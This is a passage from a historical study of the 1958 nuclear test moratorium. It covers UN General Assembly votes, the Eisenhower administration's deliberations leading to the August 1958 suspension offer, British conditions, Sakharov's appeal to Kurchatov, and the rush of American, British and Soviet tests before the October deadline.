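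All nine votes against the American text came from the Soviet bloc. India and its thirteen co-sponsors abstained. The nonaligned governments thought the American text did not go far enough.

The vote on India's draft looks more favourable to the Soviet Union, because the Soviet bloc and sixteen Asian and African countries voted for it together, but Moscow had given up seeking a vote on its own draft. Nepal's delegate wanted something that neither power had proposed. He said his government could not support the Soviet draft on tests because it did not mention inspections or the Geneva talks. He could not support the American text either, because he thought it gave too little weight to stopping tests.

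The Soviet delegate, Zorin, supported India's draft and said his vote expressed Soviet determination to end nuclear tests for good. But his government had resumed testing five weeks earlier, and Lodge took advantage of this by pointing out that the United States had already stopped and appealing to the Soviet Union to join it.

The eight Accra states split over India's draft and the American text, and only the Sudan supported both. Ethiopia, Ghana, Libya, Morocco, the Sudan and the United Arab Republic voted for India's draft, while Liberia and Tunisia abstained. Liberia, the Sudan and Tunisia voted for the American text, and the other five abstained.

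### How far the votes had moved

India's proposal for a test suspension had lost by ten votes in November 1957, and its 1958 draft lost by 14. The comparison is rough, but support had risen by three votes and opposition by seven.

The four Asian countries that had sided with Washington in 1957 did so again, and Laos, Thailand and South Africa joined them, a small change that did not favour Moscow.

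Comparing the two votes cannot isolate the effect of the Soviet halt, because the Indian texts differed and by November 1958 Washington had stopped testing and Moscow had resumed. The Soviet Union may have gained sympathy in April and lost it by October, and two votes a year apart would not show this. The votes are still evidence against the claim that the halt brought a large and lasting shift of governments towards the Soviet side.

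### Japan and other governments in between

Japan depended on the United States for its defence, but it had suffered the atomic bombings and the fallout from the Bravo test. In May 1957, The Harvard Crimson's *Bombs Away* listed the Japanese government, the West German parliament, the British Labour Party and Pope Pius XII among those that had called for a suspension of tests.

At the United Nations, Japan abstained on both the American and the Indian texts. With Austria and Sweden, it sponsored a resolution to express hope that the Geneva talks would succeed and to ask the participants to report any agreement. Nepal's delegate called this a "pious hope", and the Soviet bloc voted against the resolution because it contained too little. But it probably suited the Japanese government, which wanted tests to end and did not want to choose publicly between its American ally and its voters.

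Other allies of the United States also refrained from opposing India, including New Zealand and Iceland, which abstained. Iceland's delegate, Thor Thors, defended the right of a country without armed forces to take part in the debate. He asked whether anyone thought bombs dropped on Iceland would "smell any sweeter" than those dropped on the great powers. He then voted for the American text.

Small states used the debate to pursue aims that had little to do with whether Moscow or Washington deserved more credit. Latin American governments added a paragraph to the American resolution asking that some of the money saved by disarmament go to poorer countries. Ireland persuaded the First Committee to recognise, by 37 votes to none with 44 abstentions, the danger of more countries acquiring nuclear weapons.

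India and Yugoslavia obtained the new commission, in which every member of the United Nations had a seat. This answered part of the complaint made at Accra, but it gave the smaller countries little influence. Nogee (1960), in *The Diplomacy of Disarmament*, found that the great powers used the new commission no more than the 25-member one it replaced. They increasingly negotiated in small groups outside the United Nations, where they did not have to keep a public record or include countries they considered unnecessary. The Geneva talks on ending tests, for example, had only three participants.

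### What American assessments could measure

The US Information Agency tried to track how such events affected foreign opinion. According to *Records of the USIA Part 1* (2021), a guide to its files, the agency's reports informed the president, the secretary of state and other officials about foreign events and foreign opinion of the United States. Some reports also gave Congress statistics about the agency's work abroad, so the agency was partly using them to show that its work was useful.

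USIA's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) appeared on 17 October, less than two weeks after Sputnik's launch. It found that the satellite had greatly strengthened the credibility of Soviet propaganda and severely damaged American prestige. The analysis was informal and did not compare the same people's views before and after the launch. It may have been right about the first reactions, but it could not show how long they would last.

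Opinion surveys existed for Western Europe. In one taken after the Soviet invasion of Hungary in late 1956, people were asked what had given them a favourable impression of recent Soviet foreign policy. Only about 2 or 3 per cent mentioned moves towards peace or disarmament, even though Moscow had been proposing test bans for more than a year. The invasion had hurt the Soviet Union's reputation, so the answers are little evidence of how people would react in a calmer year. They also cannot be used to judge opinion in India, Egypt or Ghana, where the two powers were competing in 1958. The UN votes are better evidence for those countries, though they record government decisions rather than public opinion.

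### Goodwill towards Moscow and opposition to testing

The best test of whether goodwill lasted came when both powers resumed testing. On 28 July 1961, while the joint suspension still held, India asked the UN General Assembly to put *Continuation of Suspension of Nuclear and Thermo-Nuclear Tests* (1961) on its agenda. The item's title also referred to the obligation of states not to resume testing. India was treating the moratorium as something the nuclear powers owed to other countries.

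A month later the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. In *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*, Murrow told President Kennedy on 1 September 1961 that the world's press remained critical of the decision. He had also seen critical comment from uncommitted areas. Any credit Moscow had earned by halting its tests first in 1958 did not prevent people from blaming it for being the first to resume.

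The United States resumed testing in the atmosphere in April 1962. Battle told the White House in *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* that reactions in India, Indonesia and the United Arab Republic were even more restrained than officials had expected. He thought one reason was that Moscow had broken the moratorium first. He was writing within days of the first American explosion, and his superiors would have welcomed this news, but he added that opinion leaders still held both countries responsible for the cycle of testing.

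Soviet campaigning had probably done more to strengthen opposition to testing than to win affection for the Soviet Union. In 1961, American diplomats judged in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* that Moscow had worked for a decade, "with considerable success", to turn opinion against nuclear explosions. They expected a severe reaction if the United States resumed even underground tests. But Nehru had asked for a standstill before Moscow proposed one, and Asian and African governments had continued to demand it from both sides. The Soviet halt of March 1958 met half of that demand, and these governments could use it to press Washington to stop too without feeling that they owed Moscow their support.

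## How the United States came to match the halt, April to August 1958

Dulles had lost the argument at the White House on 24 March, but he reopened it at the National Security Council on 3 April, three days after the Soviet announcement. Like his opponents, he saw the halt as another Soviet attempt to damage America's reputation, but he thought it was succeeding. Officials at the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission said that an immediate end to testing would weaken American defences and favour a closed society that could spy and test in secret. According to the State Department's summary, this was the first of several meetings at which Dulles argued against them.

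He did not try to stop Hardtack. On 7 April he and Killian met Strauss, Quarles and Twining in McElroy's office to discuss its high-altitude explosions, as Strauss (1958) noted in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*. The United States fired 35 devices between 28 April and 18 August, so an American halt could not begin until four and a half months after the Soviet one.

### Four advisers and the summit

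On 26 April Dulles brought Strauss, Quarles and Killian together with four disarmament advisers from outside the government: Alfred Gruenther, former commander of NATO's forces; Robert Lovett, former secretary of defence; John McCloy, former high commissioner in West Germany; and Walter Bedell Smith, former ambassador in Moscow and former director of the CIA. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) enclosed a record of what each man said.

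Dulles told them that people abroad saw the United States as militaristic, and that this false picture probably hurt the country more than small technical advances helped it. The governments of Japan, Britain and West Germany understood the American position but were precarious. Unless the United States acted in the next few months to show that it favoured reducing arms, he said, "we may over the next few years lose Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom".

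Dulles had already looked for other gestures. Strauss had suggested shutting down the plants that made fissionable material, but the British needed theirs to generate electricity. Banning missiles from outer space sounded promising until Killian found that the Soviet Union was significantly ahead in developing them. An early end to missile tests might therefore leave the Soviet Union with a working long-range missile and the United States without one. American and German officials disagreed about inspection zones in Europe. Dulles concluded that nuclear testing was the only area where the United States could really act.

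Killian gave Eisenhower a military argument for suspending tests. After Sputnik, Eisenhower had made Killian his full-time science adviser and brought a committee of outside scientists into the White House. Bethe's group had declined in March to say whether a halt would be wise. A month later the President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that an inspected suspension after Hardtack would serve American interests on military and technical grounds. The committee judged that the United States would be ahead in warheads across a wide range of sizes, and doubted that the country needed five more years of tests for marginal improvements.

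The success of the Soviet test halt also made the committee worry that Moscow might soon call for a ban on missile tests. Its members thought that if Washington acted quickly on nuclear tests, the Soviets would find it harder to link the two.

Strauss called testing a false issue, because the danger to humanity lay in nuclear war. If testing stopped, he said, the Soviet Union would have proven warheads of up to four megatons and the means to deliver them, while the United States would lack defensive systems. He also doubted that a halt would help much with world opinion, since the goodwill from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme had soon faded. Killian answered that Hardtack would provide a warhead for the Nike-Zeus anti-missile missile. Strauss objected that the warhead would not be a clean one, and that his medical advisers thought too many explosions in the air would be dangerous.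 Killian replied that the committee had studied this, and that even firing every warhead the defence was expected to need would not raise radiation to a dangerous level.

Lovett expected a different trap, in which the Russians would reject adequate inspection, the two sides would argue about how much was enough, and the public would blame the Americans for putting up obstacles. Strauss predicted that negotiators would whittle the 70 stations down to 50, then 25, then 10. McCloy thought that even ten would be worth having, because Moscow would have accepted the principle of inspection.

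McCloy and Lovett still came to favour an American announcement, mainly because of the summit that Moscow wanted. If Eisenhower agreed at the summit to stop testing and got nothing on Germany or Eastern Europe, McCloy argued, the United States would in effect have abandoned its position on both. It would be better to act alone than to "say yes to a Soviet proposal". Gruenther worried that the United States would find it hard to resume testing once it had stopped, but Dulles satisfied him by suggesting a suspension in stages.

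### The memorandum of 30 April

Four days later Dulles sent Eisenhower his recommendations from the State Department. He wrote that as long as the United States insisted on its freedom to test, "the wide opposition to our position shields the Soviet Union from pressure". Moscow could avoid answering the American proposals for a cut-off and aerial inspection because foreigners were arguing about American tests. If Washington gave way on testing, it could turn pressure from other countries against the Soviet Union.

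Dulles proposed an initial suspension of perhaps six months, while negotiators agreed on an inspection system. The suspension would last a further year while the two sides installed the system, and would continue after that if they made progress on other disarmament. If the United States had to resume testing, it might test only underground or at very high altitude. He drew on Killian's argument that further testing would help the Soviet programme more than the American one, and described the military gains from testing as slight compared with the risk of "moral isolation".

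Dulles reported that the four advisers agreed with this analysis, though he admitted that his summary might make the discussion seem more definite than it had been. The summary did leave out some of their reservations. Lovett had said that a halt would have a doubtful effect, and he supported the move only if it made a summit less likely. Smith had warned against expecting the Soviets to accept adequate inspection. The advisers supported an announcement, but not all of them shared Dulles's reason for making one.

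Eisenhower did not decide at once. He marked the memorandum for filing and wrote on it that he and Dulles were to discuss its last paragraph further, according to the source notes in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, part of the State Department's published document collection, Foreign Relations of the United States. When they spoke on 2 May, Dulles wanted a meeting on a possible suspension as soon as he returned from a trip. The president then asked about the bill to let Britain have American weapons information, as Boster reported in *Record of Conversation Between Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles*.

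### How technical talks became a commitment

Khrushchev answered Eisenhower's offer of a joint technical study on 9 May, and on 24 May the United States sent a letter with arrangements for experts to meet in Geneva. Dulles had discussed the Western team with Killian and other officials in the preceding days. The *Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States shows that they expected political trouble even in a scientific meeting. Farley preferred a chairman known to favour a test suspension, so that Moscow could not blame a failure on the American choice. They eventually chose James Fisk, who advised the Atomic Energy Commission.

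Killian wanted the experts to design an "all-out" inspection system and then describe what lesser ones could do. Dulles was prepared to accept much less than certainty. He thought the government might decide that Moscow would not risk cheating if the system had a 50 to 75 per cent chance of catching a test.

In June 1958, Dulles did not expect the talks to lead to a test halt. He told Macmillan, who was visiting Washington, that the Soviets would probably reject the minimum controls that American experts considered necessary, though the talks would at least reveal Soviet thinking. If Moscow did accept, Washington was inclined to suspend tests for one or two years and to extend the suspension only if the two sides made progress on other disarmament. Another *Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States records Macmillan's warning that it would be very difficult to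 resume testing after two years.

The conference opened on 1 July, with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania on the other. Nine days later Eisenhower and Dulles talked about testing during a visit to Ottawa. The president said he was inclined to tell the Atomic Energy Commission to add to Hardtack any tests that it and the Pentagon really needed, because the government would probably have to make a political decision soon. Joseph Greene (1958), Dulles's special assistant, recorded the remark in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*.

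Eisenhower was planning to finish the important tests and then stop, as he had criticised the Soviets for doing in the spring. His remark also shows that, six weeks before he offered a halt and before the scientists in Geneva had reached their conclusions, he already thought one was likely.

### Less fallout or no tests

Meanwhile, some who wanted to continue testing had decided they would have to make a concession. On 7 May, the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee told the commission that the country was "approaching a crisis" over tests. Its members thought most popular arguments against testing were exaggerated, but they found widespread uneasiness about fallout, which many sincere scientists shared. They noted that Eisenhower had spoken publicly of a possible change of policy after the Hardtack test series, and unanimously wanted a statement before the series ended.

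The committee recommended that the United States do most of its testing underground and limit the fission yield of Western tests in the atmosphere to one megaton a year, provided the Russians accepted a similar limit. This would cut the yearly addition to potential fallout to 10 to 20 per cent of the average for the previous four years. The policy would hinder the weapons programme so little that the country might keep to it for some time even if the Soviet Union refused. If necessary, the government could stop all tests above ground for about two years, but the committee thought going any further would seriously endanger the country. Strauss gave Dulles the report on 16 May and said the United States could promise to test only in ways that produced no fallout, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958).

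Strauss left the commission that summer, and his successor, John McCone, proposed a similar plan. Willard Libby and Edward Teller, who now directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, sent McCone a message that Foreign Relations of the United States (1958) prints with Dulles's note of 30 July. They suggested either limiting each country to one megaton of fission fallout a year or banning all fallout beyond the test site, which would still allow underground tests. They warned that otherwise public opinion might force the United States to stop testing completely.

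The plan would have met most of the health objections to testing, but Farley recommended rejecting it. In a paper enclosed in *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant*, he argued that Moscow would refuse a mere limit and go on exploiting "its own unilateral suspension in world-wide propaganda". He added that the Soviets could avoid the inspection they were close to accepting in Geneva, and that a limit would neither discourage other countries from developing the bomb nor freeze weapons development while the United States was ahead.

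He instead proposed a complete three-year suspension, because the inspection system would take 18 to 24 months to install. The United States would announce that it would resume testing if the countries had not agreed on an inspected cut-off by then. Farley had feared a unilateral Soviet halt in March, and by August he was citing it as a reason Washington could offer nothing less than a halt of its own.

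### The Geneva finding and the August meetings

Besides the network of 160 to 170 land stations, the experts in Geneva had considered a system of 650. Farley told his colleagues that the larger system would identify explosions down to one kiloton, while the smaller one would identify explosions down to five kilotons with 90 per cent reliability and have some ability to catch weaker ones.

Shortly before 10 August, when the United Nations was due to publish a report on radiation, Dulles told a meeting of the departments that his first reaction to McCone's plan had been favourable, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation* printed in Foreign Relations of the United States. He now thought that the United States would suffer badly in world opinion if the experts agreed on a monitoring system and the governments did not put it into effect. He also thought that Japan, India and the governments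 likely to come to power in Britain and Germany would not support continued testing. He considered the danger of being "isolated, encircled and strangled" greater than the threat of a massive nuclear attack, as long as the country could retaliate.

Quarles still believed that stopping tests would hurt the United States militarily. But he thought McCone's plan was no longer available, because by entering the Geneva talks the United States had implicitly committed itself to a suspension if inspection proved possible. McCone denied any such commitment. Killian, who had at first liked the idea of limited tests, now agreed with Quarles. He said the problem now came from the Geneva discussions rather than from radiation.

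Quarles wanted to exempt every explosion too small for the system to detect reliably, because he assumed that "anything we cannot detect the Soviets will do". The laboratories could then keep working on small devices. Dulles asked how the United States would prove that a suspicious explosion had been larger than five kilotons. Quarles conceded that nobody could measure an explosion's size precisely and that somebody would have to adjudicate. Dulles reserved the State Department's position on the exemption.

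McCone pointed out that the experts were designing a system to detect underground tests when there had been only one such explosion, Rainier. American underground tests that autumn supported his concern. According to the State Department, they showed that the experts' confidence in identifying five-kiloton explosions was justified only at 20 kilotons and above. If Washington had known this in August, McCone and Quarles would have had a much stronger argument against relying on the Geneva system.

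Dulles noted in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles* that on 12 August he suggested a small meeting to settle the policy and learned that Eisenhower had already asked for one. On 15 August the Joint Chiefs sent McElroy another opinion against stopping tests. Eisenhower's advisers met on 18 August, the day of the last Hardtack explosion. Foreign Relations of the United States lists a draft presidential statement from that day and a letter about it from Eisenhower to Macmillan on 19 August. Eisenhower had therefore settled on a public offer by 19 August, before the Geneva conference formally ended on 21 August.

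### Britain's price

Macmillan could have embarrassed Washington by going on testing alone. His government wanted to finish its 1958 tests and would not give up later ones unless it received the results of American tests, which American law did not allow Washington to share. But British voters wanted testing to end, and Macmillan told the Americans that a suspension was the only result he could foresee from a summit.

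Congress removed the main obstacle on 2 July by amending the Atomic Energy Act. The next day Eisenhower sent Congress an agreement to exchange classified information with Britain and sell Britain a nuclear submarine reactor with ten years' fuel. Congress had 30 days to veto the agreement but did not.

Macmillan wanted a firmer promise when Eisenhower told him about the planned offer, and on 20 August he asked in *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower* whether "the law will permit" the Americans to give Britain information that a halt would prevent it from getting for itself. Strauss assured Eisenhower the same day that the law would permit this, and on 21 August the president urged Libby to exchange information generously. The same day, Macmillan thanked Dulles for these "clear assurances" in *Message From Macmillan to John Foster Dulles*.

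Macmillan also asked for more time. He wrote in a second *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower* that British tests would not be finished until mid-October at the earliest, and that if the West made its offer before the UN General Assembly met, other governments would only ask for more. In *Telegram Dulte 2 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, Dulles agreed to start the suspension on 31 October because of the British concerns, but put off the announcement by only a day or two.

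Macmillan feared that by offering to stop testing so early, the West might lose its best chance of making the Russians accept international controls. He said that protecting the British weapons programme was not his only concern. He still agreed to issue a parallel statement because he understood that Washington wanted to "recover the initiative with world opinion", as he wrote in a third *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower*.

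### The offer of 22 August

On 20 August, Eisenhower discussed the timing with Herter, Killian and others. Herter said they could wait a week for the full Geneva report, but the Soviets might use the time to start a propaganda campaign and spoil the effect. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Herter also thought that shortening the suspension to nine months would make it look as if the Americans were stopping only until they were ready for another series in mid-1959. American officials had made the same complaint about Moscow in April and were now trying to avoid it themselves.

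That evening, informed sources had already told United Press International that the government had decided on a temporary suspension, according to the New Zealand newspaper report *Suspension of H-Tests* (The Press, 1958).

Two days later Eisenhower welcomed the Geneva experts' conclusion and offered to negotiate a test suspension under international control. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1958), he promised to stop American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, which he was ready to open on 31 October. The other countries that had tested nuclear weapons would first have to accept the plan in principle, and the promise would lapse if the Soviet Union resumed testing.

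After that, the United States would extend the suspension one year at a time if it found that the inspection system was "installed and working effectively" and that the parties were making satisfactory progress on major arms control measures. The agreement would also have to deal with explosions for peaceful purposes.

The most important concession was that Eisenhower would now suspend tests for the first year once talks began, without inspectors or a cut-off. In August 1957 he had said, in *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension Among U.S. Disarmament Proposals*, that the United States would test as its security required until a first arms agreement came into force. Quarles had wanted an agreed method of inspection before any suspension, and the cut-off in operation before the suspension became indefinite. The offer referred more loosely to "major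 and substantial arms control measures", and the first-year suspension made no exception for small explosions.

The conditions protected the United States from a long halt with nothing in return. Eisenhower had mocked the "small type" in the Soviet announcement, but his own offer had more conditions. Although he did not mention the Soviet halt directly, he acknowledged it by referring to the possibility that the Soviet Union had "resumed" testing.

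### Which argument moved whom

The internal discussions show a government in which people arrived at a similar policy for different reasons.

| Person | Earlier position | Position in August | Main reason for accepting a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dulles | From March, stop after Hardtack | Two years without any tests | The United States was losing friends and allies |
| Killian | In April, an inspected suspension after Hardtack | A suspension, with very small tests exempt | The American lead, and later the Geneva talks |
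| Quarles | No halt without other arms control gains | Two years, with very small tests exempt | Washington had committed itself by going to Geneva |
| McCone | Limits on fallout | Still sceptical of a complete suspension | None |
| Macmillan | No halt without American weapons information | A parallel British statement | American assurances, and the wish to regain the initiative |

None of them argued that the Soviet halt showed Moscow's intentions were peaceful. Smith, Lovett and Dulles all expected the Soviets to refuse adequate inspection. Later signs of Soviet seriousness came from the negotiations. Fisk reported from Geneva on 25 July that the Soviets were interested in an agreement, and the embassy in Moscow sent a similar report the next day. The halt influenced Washington through pressure from third parties, which for Dulles were mainly allied countries. In August he named India among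 the countries that would turn away from the United States, but he usually worried more about Japan, Britain and Germany, where the United States had bases and the opposition might win an election.

Historians weigh the pressures on Eisenhower differently. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978), a history of the public debate over testing, stresses the fear of fallout. Benjamin Greene's *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007) emphasises that the president himself took an early interest in a ban, and that Strauss and his allies dominated the scientific advice he received until Killian arrived.

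Fallout was one reason so many people opposed the tests, and the General Advisory Committee's report shows that even the commission's own scientists had become anxious about it. But fear of fallout alone was a reason to adopt McCone's plan, which called for cleaner or underground tests and no halt. Officials rejected that plan because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing completely and because the Geneva experts were discussing how to police a complete halt. Public alarm made some change likely, and these two developments largely explain why the change was a suspension.

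The science advisers had recommended considering a halt before Moscow acted. On 29 October 1957 the physicist Isidor Rabi told Eisenhower that the Soviet long-range missile warhead had a defect, and that the United States should think about ending tests at once, before the Soviets corrected it. The *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) in Foreign Relations of the United States lists Strauss among those present. The advice alone did not persuade Eisenhower to stop testing then. In 1958 it let Dulles tell the president that a halt would do little harm, and Killian could answer Strauss on technical points that Dulles could not judge.

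The belief in an American lead had also failed to produce a halt when Murray put it forward in 1955. That belief persuaded Killian's committee, but Quarles replied that a lead in warheads mattered less when the two countries needed different warheads. CNA found that rival powers cooperate on nuclear risks more readily when neither is thinking about relative gains, but in 1958 both sides of the argument in Washington were thinking about them. Killian could support a suspension because he expected it to preserve an American advantage.

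The end of Hardtack meant that the United States had less to lose from a halt, and it largely determined when one could start. But the United States had also finished large Pacific series in 1954 and 1956 without offering to stop testing. The change in the Atomic Energy Act removed the British objection, which in January had been one of Eisenhower's main reasons for waiting. Both events made August a convenient time to act, but neither gave the United States a reason to want a halt.

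### Without the Soviet announcement

Dulles made his proposal of 24 March, a week before the Soviet announcement, because he expected that announcement, so the proposal does not prove that the United States would have stopped testing anyway. Eisenhower's response to Stassen's plan in January is a better guide to American policy without Soviet pressure. He agreed that world opinion mattered but kept the old disarmament package.

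The State Department's summary presents the same difficulty. It says that the administration agreed the Soviet initiative required a "new and more flexible position", and refers to a conference with Eisenhower. Goodpaster wrote the record of that conference on 28 March, three days before the halt. American policy was already becoming more flexible, but Dulles had by then warned the president about what Moscow was going to do.

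The United States would still have faced pressure over testing without the Soviet halt. Hardtack would have added fallout, the UN report on radiation would have appeared in August, and India would have raised testing again in the General Assembly. Killian's committee might well have reached the same technical conclusions. The United States would therefore probably have offered something new on testing by the end of 1958.

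Without the Soviet halt, American policy would more likely have been a limit on fallout or a suspension that began only after an agreement on inspection. Strauss, McCone and the General Advisory Committee were ready to accept a fallout limit, and Dulles initially liked the idea. Farley had favoured the delayed suspension in March. Dulles and Farley would have had less reason, without the halt, to insist on a complete stop or to begin it before the two sides had agreed on inspection. The Geneva conference would also have been less likely that summer, because it grew out of Eisenhower's reply to Khrushchev's letter about the halt.

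The Soviet halt therefore probably brought an American suspension forward by some months, perhaps longer, and made it more complete. In August, Farley urged his colleagues to act promptly after Geneva, because if they waited for a Soviet propaganda campaign, people would think that Moscow had forced them to change their policy.

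## The return to testing and the overlapping halt, August to November 1958

On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests from 31 October. On 30 August, Khrushchev told the party newspaper Pravda that Western testing had released the Soviet Union from its promise to halt its own tests, and Moscow prepared to resume them.

### Khrushchev's answer to the Western offer

The Soviet mission to the United Nations circulated the interview a week later in Arkadev's *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1958). In it, Khrushchev complained that the United States had set off more than thirty nuclear explosions between 28 April and 26 July, and that Britain had begun a new series on 22 August, the same day it said it was ready to negotiate. He called a one-year suspension meaningless because, he said, a country needed a year to prepare its next series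 anyway. In April, Eisenhower had made a similar complaint about the Soviet halt.

Khrushchev accepted 31 October as the date for talks and proposed holding them in Geneva. But he wanted the talks to end all tests by all countries permanently, whereas in 1957 the Soviet Union had asked for a halt of only two or three years. He also wanted the talks to take no more than two or three weeks.

He did not say whether the Soviet Union would test again. In *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles*, a State Department intelligence note written the same day, Cumming guessed that it would. Soviet propagandists had been calling 31 October too late, so Khrushchev's acceptance of the date suggested that he wanted to use the interval to test. Cumming expected Moscow to calculate that world opinion would excuse new Soviet tests after the intensive Western ones. He also thought the interview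 strengthened the view that in March Moscow had been "exploiting a normal interval between Soviet tests for political purposes", since August and the autumn were its usual testing season.

Khrushchev was more open with a Japanese visitor, Professor K. Yasui, who spoke to him about Japan's movement against nuclear weapons. He told Yasui on 13 September that tests would begin in early October and that the press would announce them beforehand so that ships could leave the northern seas, according to the Digital Archive's *A Brief Record of Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Prof. K. Yasui* (1958). He said he could not let the United States and Britain go on testing and change a balance of forces that had developed in Moscow's favour.

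He also hoped that people in the United States, West Germany and Japan would use the Soviet tests to force Washington and London to agree to an immediate halt. He had stopped testing in March to create the same pressure.

### Sakharov's appeal

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, tried to prevent the new series. The year before, Kurchatov had asked him for an article attacking the American "clean bomb". For the article, Sakharov calculated that radioactive carbon from a one-megaton clean bomb would kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Most of his Soviet colleagues thought the tests practically safe.

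Sakharov later wrote that he feared new Soviet tests would delay a ban for several years. During that time countries might explode tens or even hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere, with hundreds of thousands or millions of new victims. In September 1958 he took five proposals to Kurchatov, whom he considered the only person with any chance of influencing Khrushchev:

1. Hold no tests for a year after Khrushchev's announcement.
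2. Redesign the devices awaiting tests so that the armed forces could in principle deploy them untested.
3. Abandon the rule that the armed forces could not adopt any device without a test.
4. Invest heavily in computers, so that calculations could replace some tests.
5. Develop experiments to check particular functions of a device without a full explosion.

Most of the list set out work that would keep a weapons laboratory useful without tests. Sakharov was not asking the Soviet Union to give up new weapons, and this work was his answer to colleagues who thought a halt would leave them with nothing to do.

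Sakharov and Kurchatov talked for about an hour at Kurchatov's cottage in the grounds of his institute. Kurchatov had been ill, and his doctors had restricted his working hours. He basically agreed with Sakharov and promised to fly to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday, if his doctors allowed it. He made the trip to Yalta, but Khrushchev rejected the proposals. Sakharov did not know what the two men said, but he heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and no longer trusted Kurchatov, who died a year and a half later.

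Kurchatov may have arrived too late, because by 13 September Khrushchev already had a date for the tests and was about to warn shipping. Sakharov remembered the tests as coming a couple of months after he met Kurchatov, but they began on 30 September. Either the meeting was earlier than he recalled or the interval was only a few weeks.

Sakharov conceded that the tests were a great success and technically important. The largest were of warheads for new missiles, including the R-7, the type of rocket that had launched Sputnik. Sakharov wanted to abolish the rule that barred the armed forces from adopting untested warheads. The rule applied to these missile warheads, which helps to explain why Khrushchev refused.

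### Three countries hurry to finish

The American laboratories had been asking for a series of underground and safety tests since late 1957. Eisenhower withheld approval until late August because he did not want to endanger the disarmament talks, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II*. He approved the series within a week of offering to stop testing, and it grew to 37 shots in seven weeks. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation HARDTACK II* divides them into 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments, most of which tested whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion.

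Counts of the Soviet tests differ. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005), which draws mainly on Russian publications, lists 19 shots at that Arctic site between 30 September and 25 October, including two failures with almost no yield. CNA counts 17 in the same weeks, which matches the list without the failures, and adds two more on 1 and 3 November. The total is therefore 21 attempts, of which 19 were successful explosions.

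| Country | Dates in 1958 | Shots | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 August to 23 September | 4 | Tests at Christmas Island in the Pacific |
| United States | 12 September to 30 October | 37 | 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments |
| Soviet Union | 30 September to 3 November | 21 | 19 at Novaya Zemlya, two of them failures, and two carried up by rocket |

The number of shots is a poor guide to the fallout. The Americans were testing small weapons in Nevada, and Time put their final underground explosion at about 20 kilotons. The Novaya Zemlya yields listed by Khalturin and colleagues total about 12.8 megatons, nearly four times the total for the Soviet tests of early 1958. Sakharov estimated 6,600 deaths per megaton, which implies that the Novaya Zemlya tests would eventually kill about 85,000 people.

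The Americans tried to use the last hours before the deadline. An armed device called Adams hung from a balloon above the Nevada desert all through 31 October. Shortly after midnight the crew lowered and disarmed it.

### The claim to match Western tests

In late October Zorin told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would keep testing until it had roughly matched the West's number of tests for the year. Sobolev (1958), in *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*, passed on a government statement that the UN received that day. In it the Soviet government demanded a "one-to-one ratio", under which it could hold as many tests after resuming as the United States and Britain together had held since 31 March.

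The statement put the American total at "some fifty", which implied that the Soviet Union could hold about thirty more tests. Moscow's estimate was reasonable, since Hardtack and Hardtack II comprised 72 shots, or 54 without the 18 Nevada safety experiments.

The Soviet government also said it would give up this right and stop testing at once if the West signed a permanent ban, but it rejected a one-year suspension. The quota matched the one in the secret fallback that Gromyko had described to the Chinese ambassador, so the public claim reflected a real concern with parity. Moscow was also using the claim to bargain.

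On 28 October Dulles gave reporters another explanation for Soviet behaviour. He said that, according to some Western experts, the summer's technical talks had shown Soviet scientists how far behind they were, so Moscow had lost interest in a suspension. The Soviet government replied that the scientists in Geneva had not discussed weapons development. Later events also fit Dulles's theory badly, because a government that had lost interest would hardly have stopped testing within a week, well short of the number it claimed.

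### The last Soviet tests and Eisenhower's reply

The Geneva talks opened on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. The Soviet Union continued, exploding two devices of about ten kilotons each on 1 and 3 November. Rockets had carried them up from the Kapustin Yar missile range in southern Russia.

Eisenhower stopped American testing even though the Soviet Union had already been testing for a month and he could have treated his offer as void. Four days after the last Soviet explosion, Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the new Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation. He said it would still continue its suspension "for the time being", and that he understood Britain would do the same. He would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop too.

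He also accused Moscow of testing in defiance of a General Assembly resolution against tests during the talks. The charge was not quite fair, because the Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 November, the day after the last Soviet test, although its First Committee had approved the text early on 1 November.

According to CNA, Eisenhower was patient because he hoped the Soviets would stop and because he thought the rush before the deadline had produced "more testing than thinking". The American laboratories had months of results to study, so they lost very little by waiting, just as the Soviet laboratories had lost very little in March.

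Both governments had reserved the right to resume testing if the other side tested, and in early November each could claim that the other had released it from its commitment. If Eisenhower had used this right, as Khrushchev had, the suspension would have ended in its first week.

### Was the March promise empty?

When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it kept to the literal terms of its conditional promise, because the other nuclear powers had since fired dozens of devices. Khrushchev also gave a month's notice before the first of the new Soviet tests.

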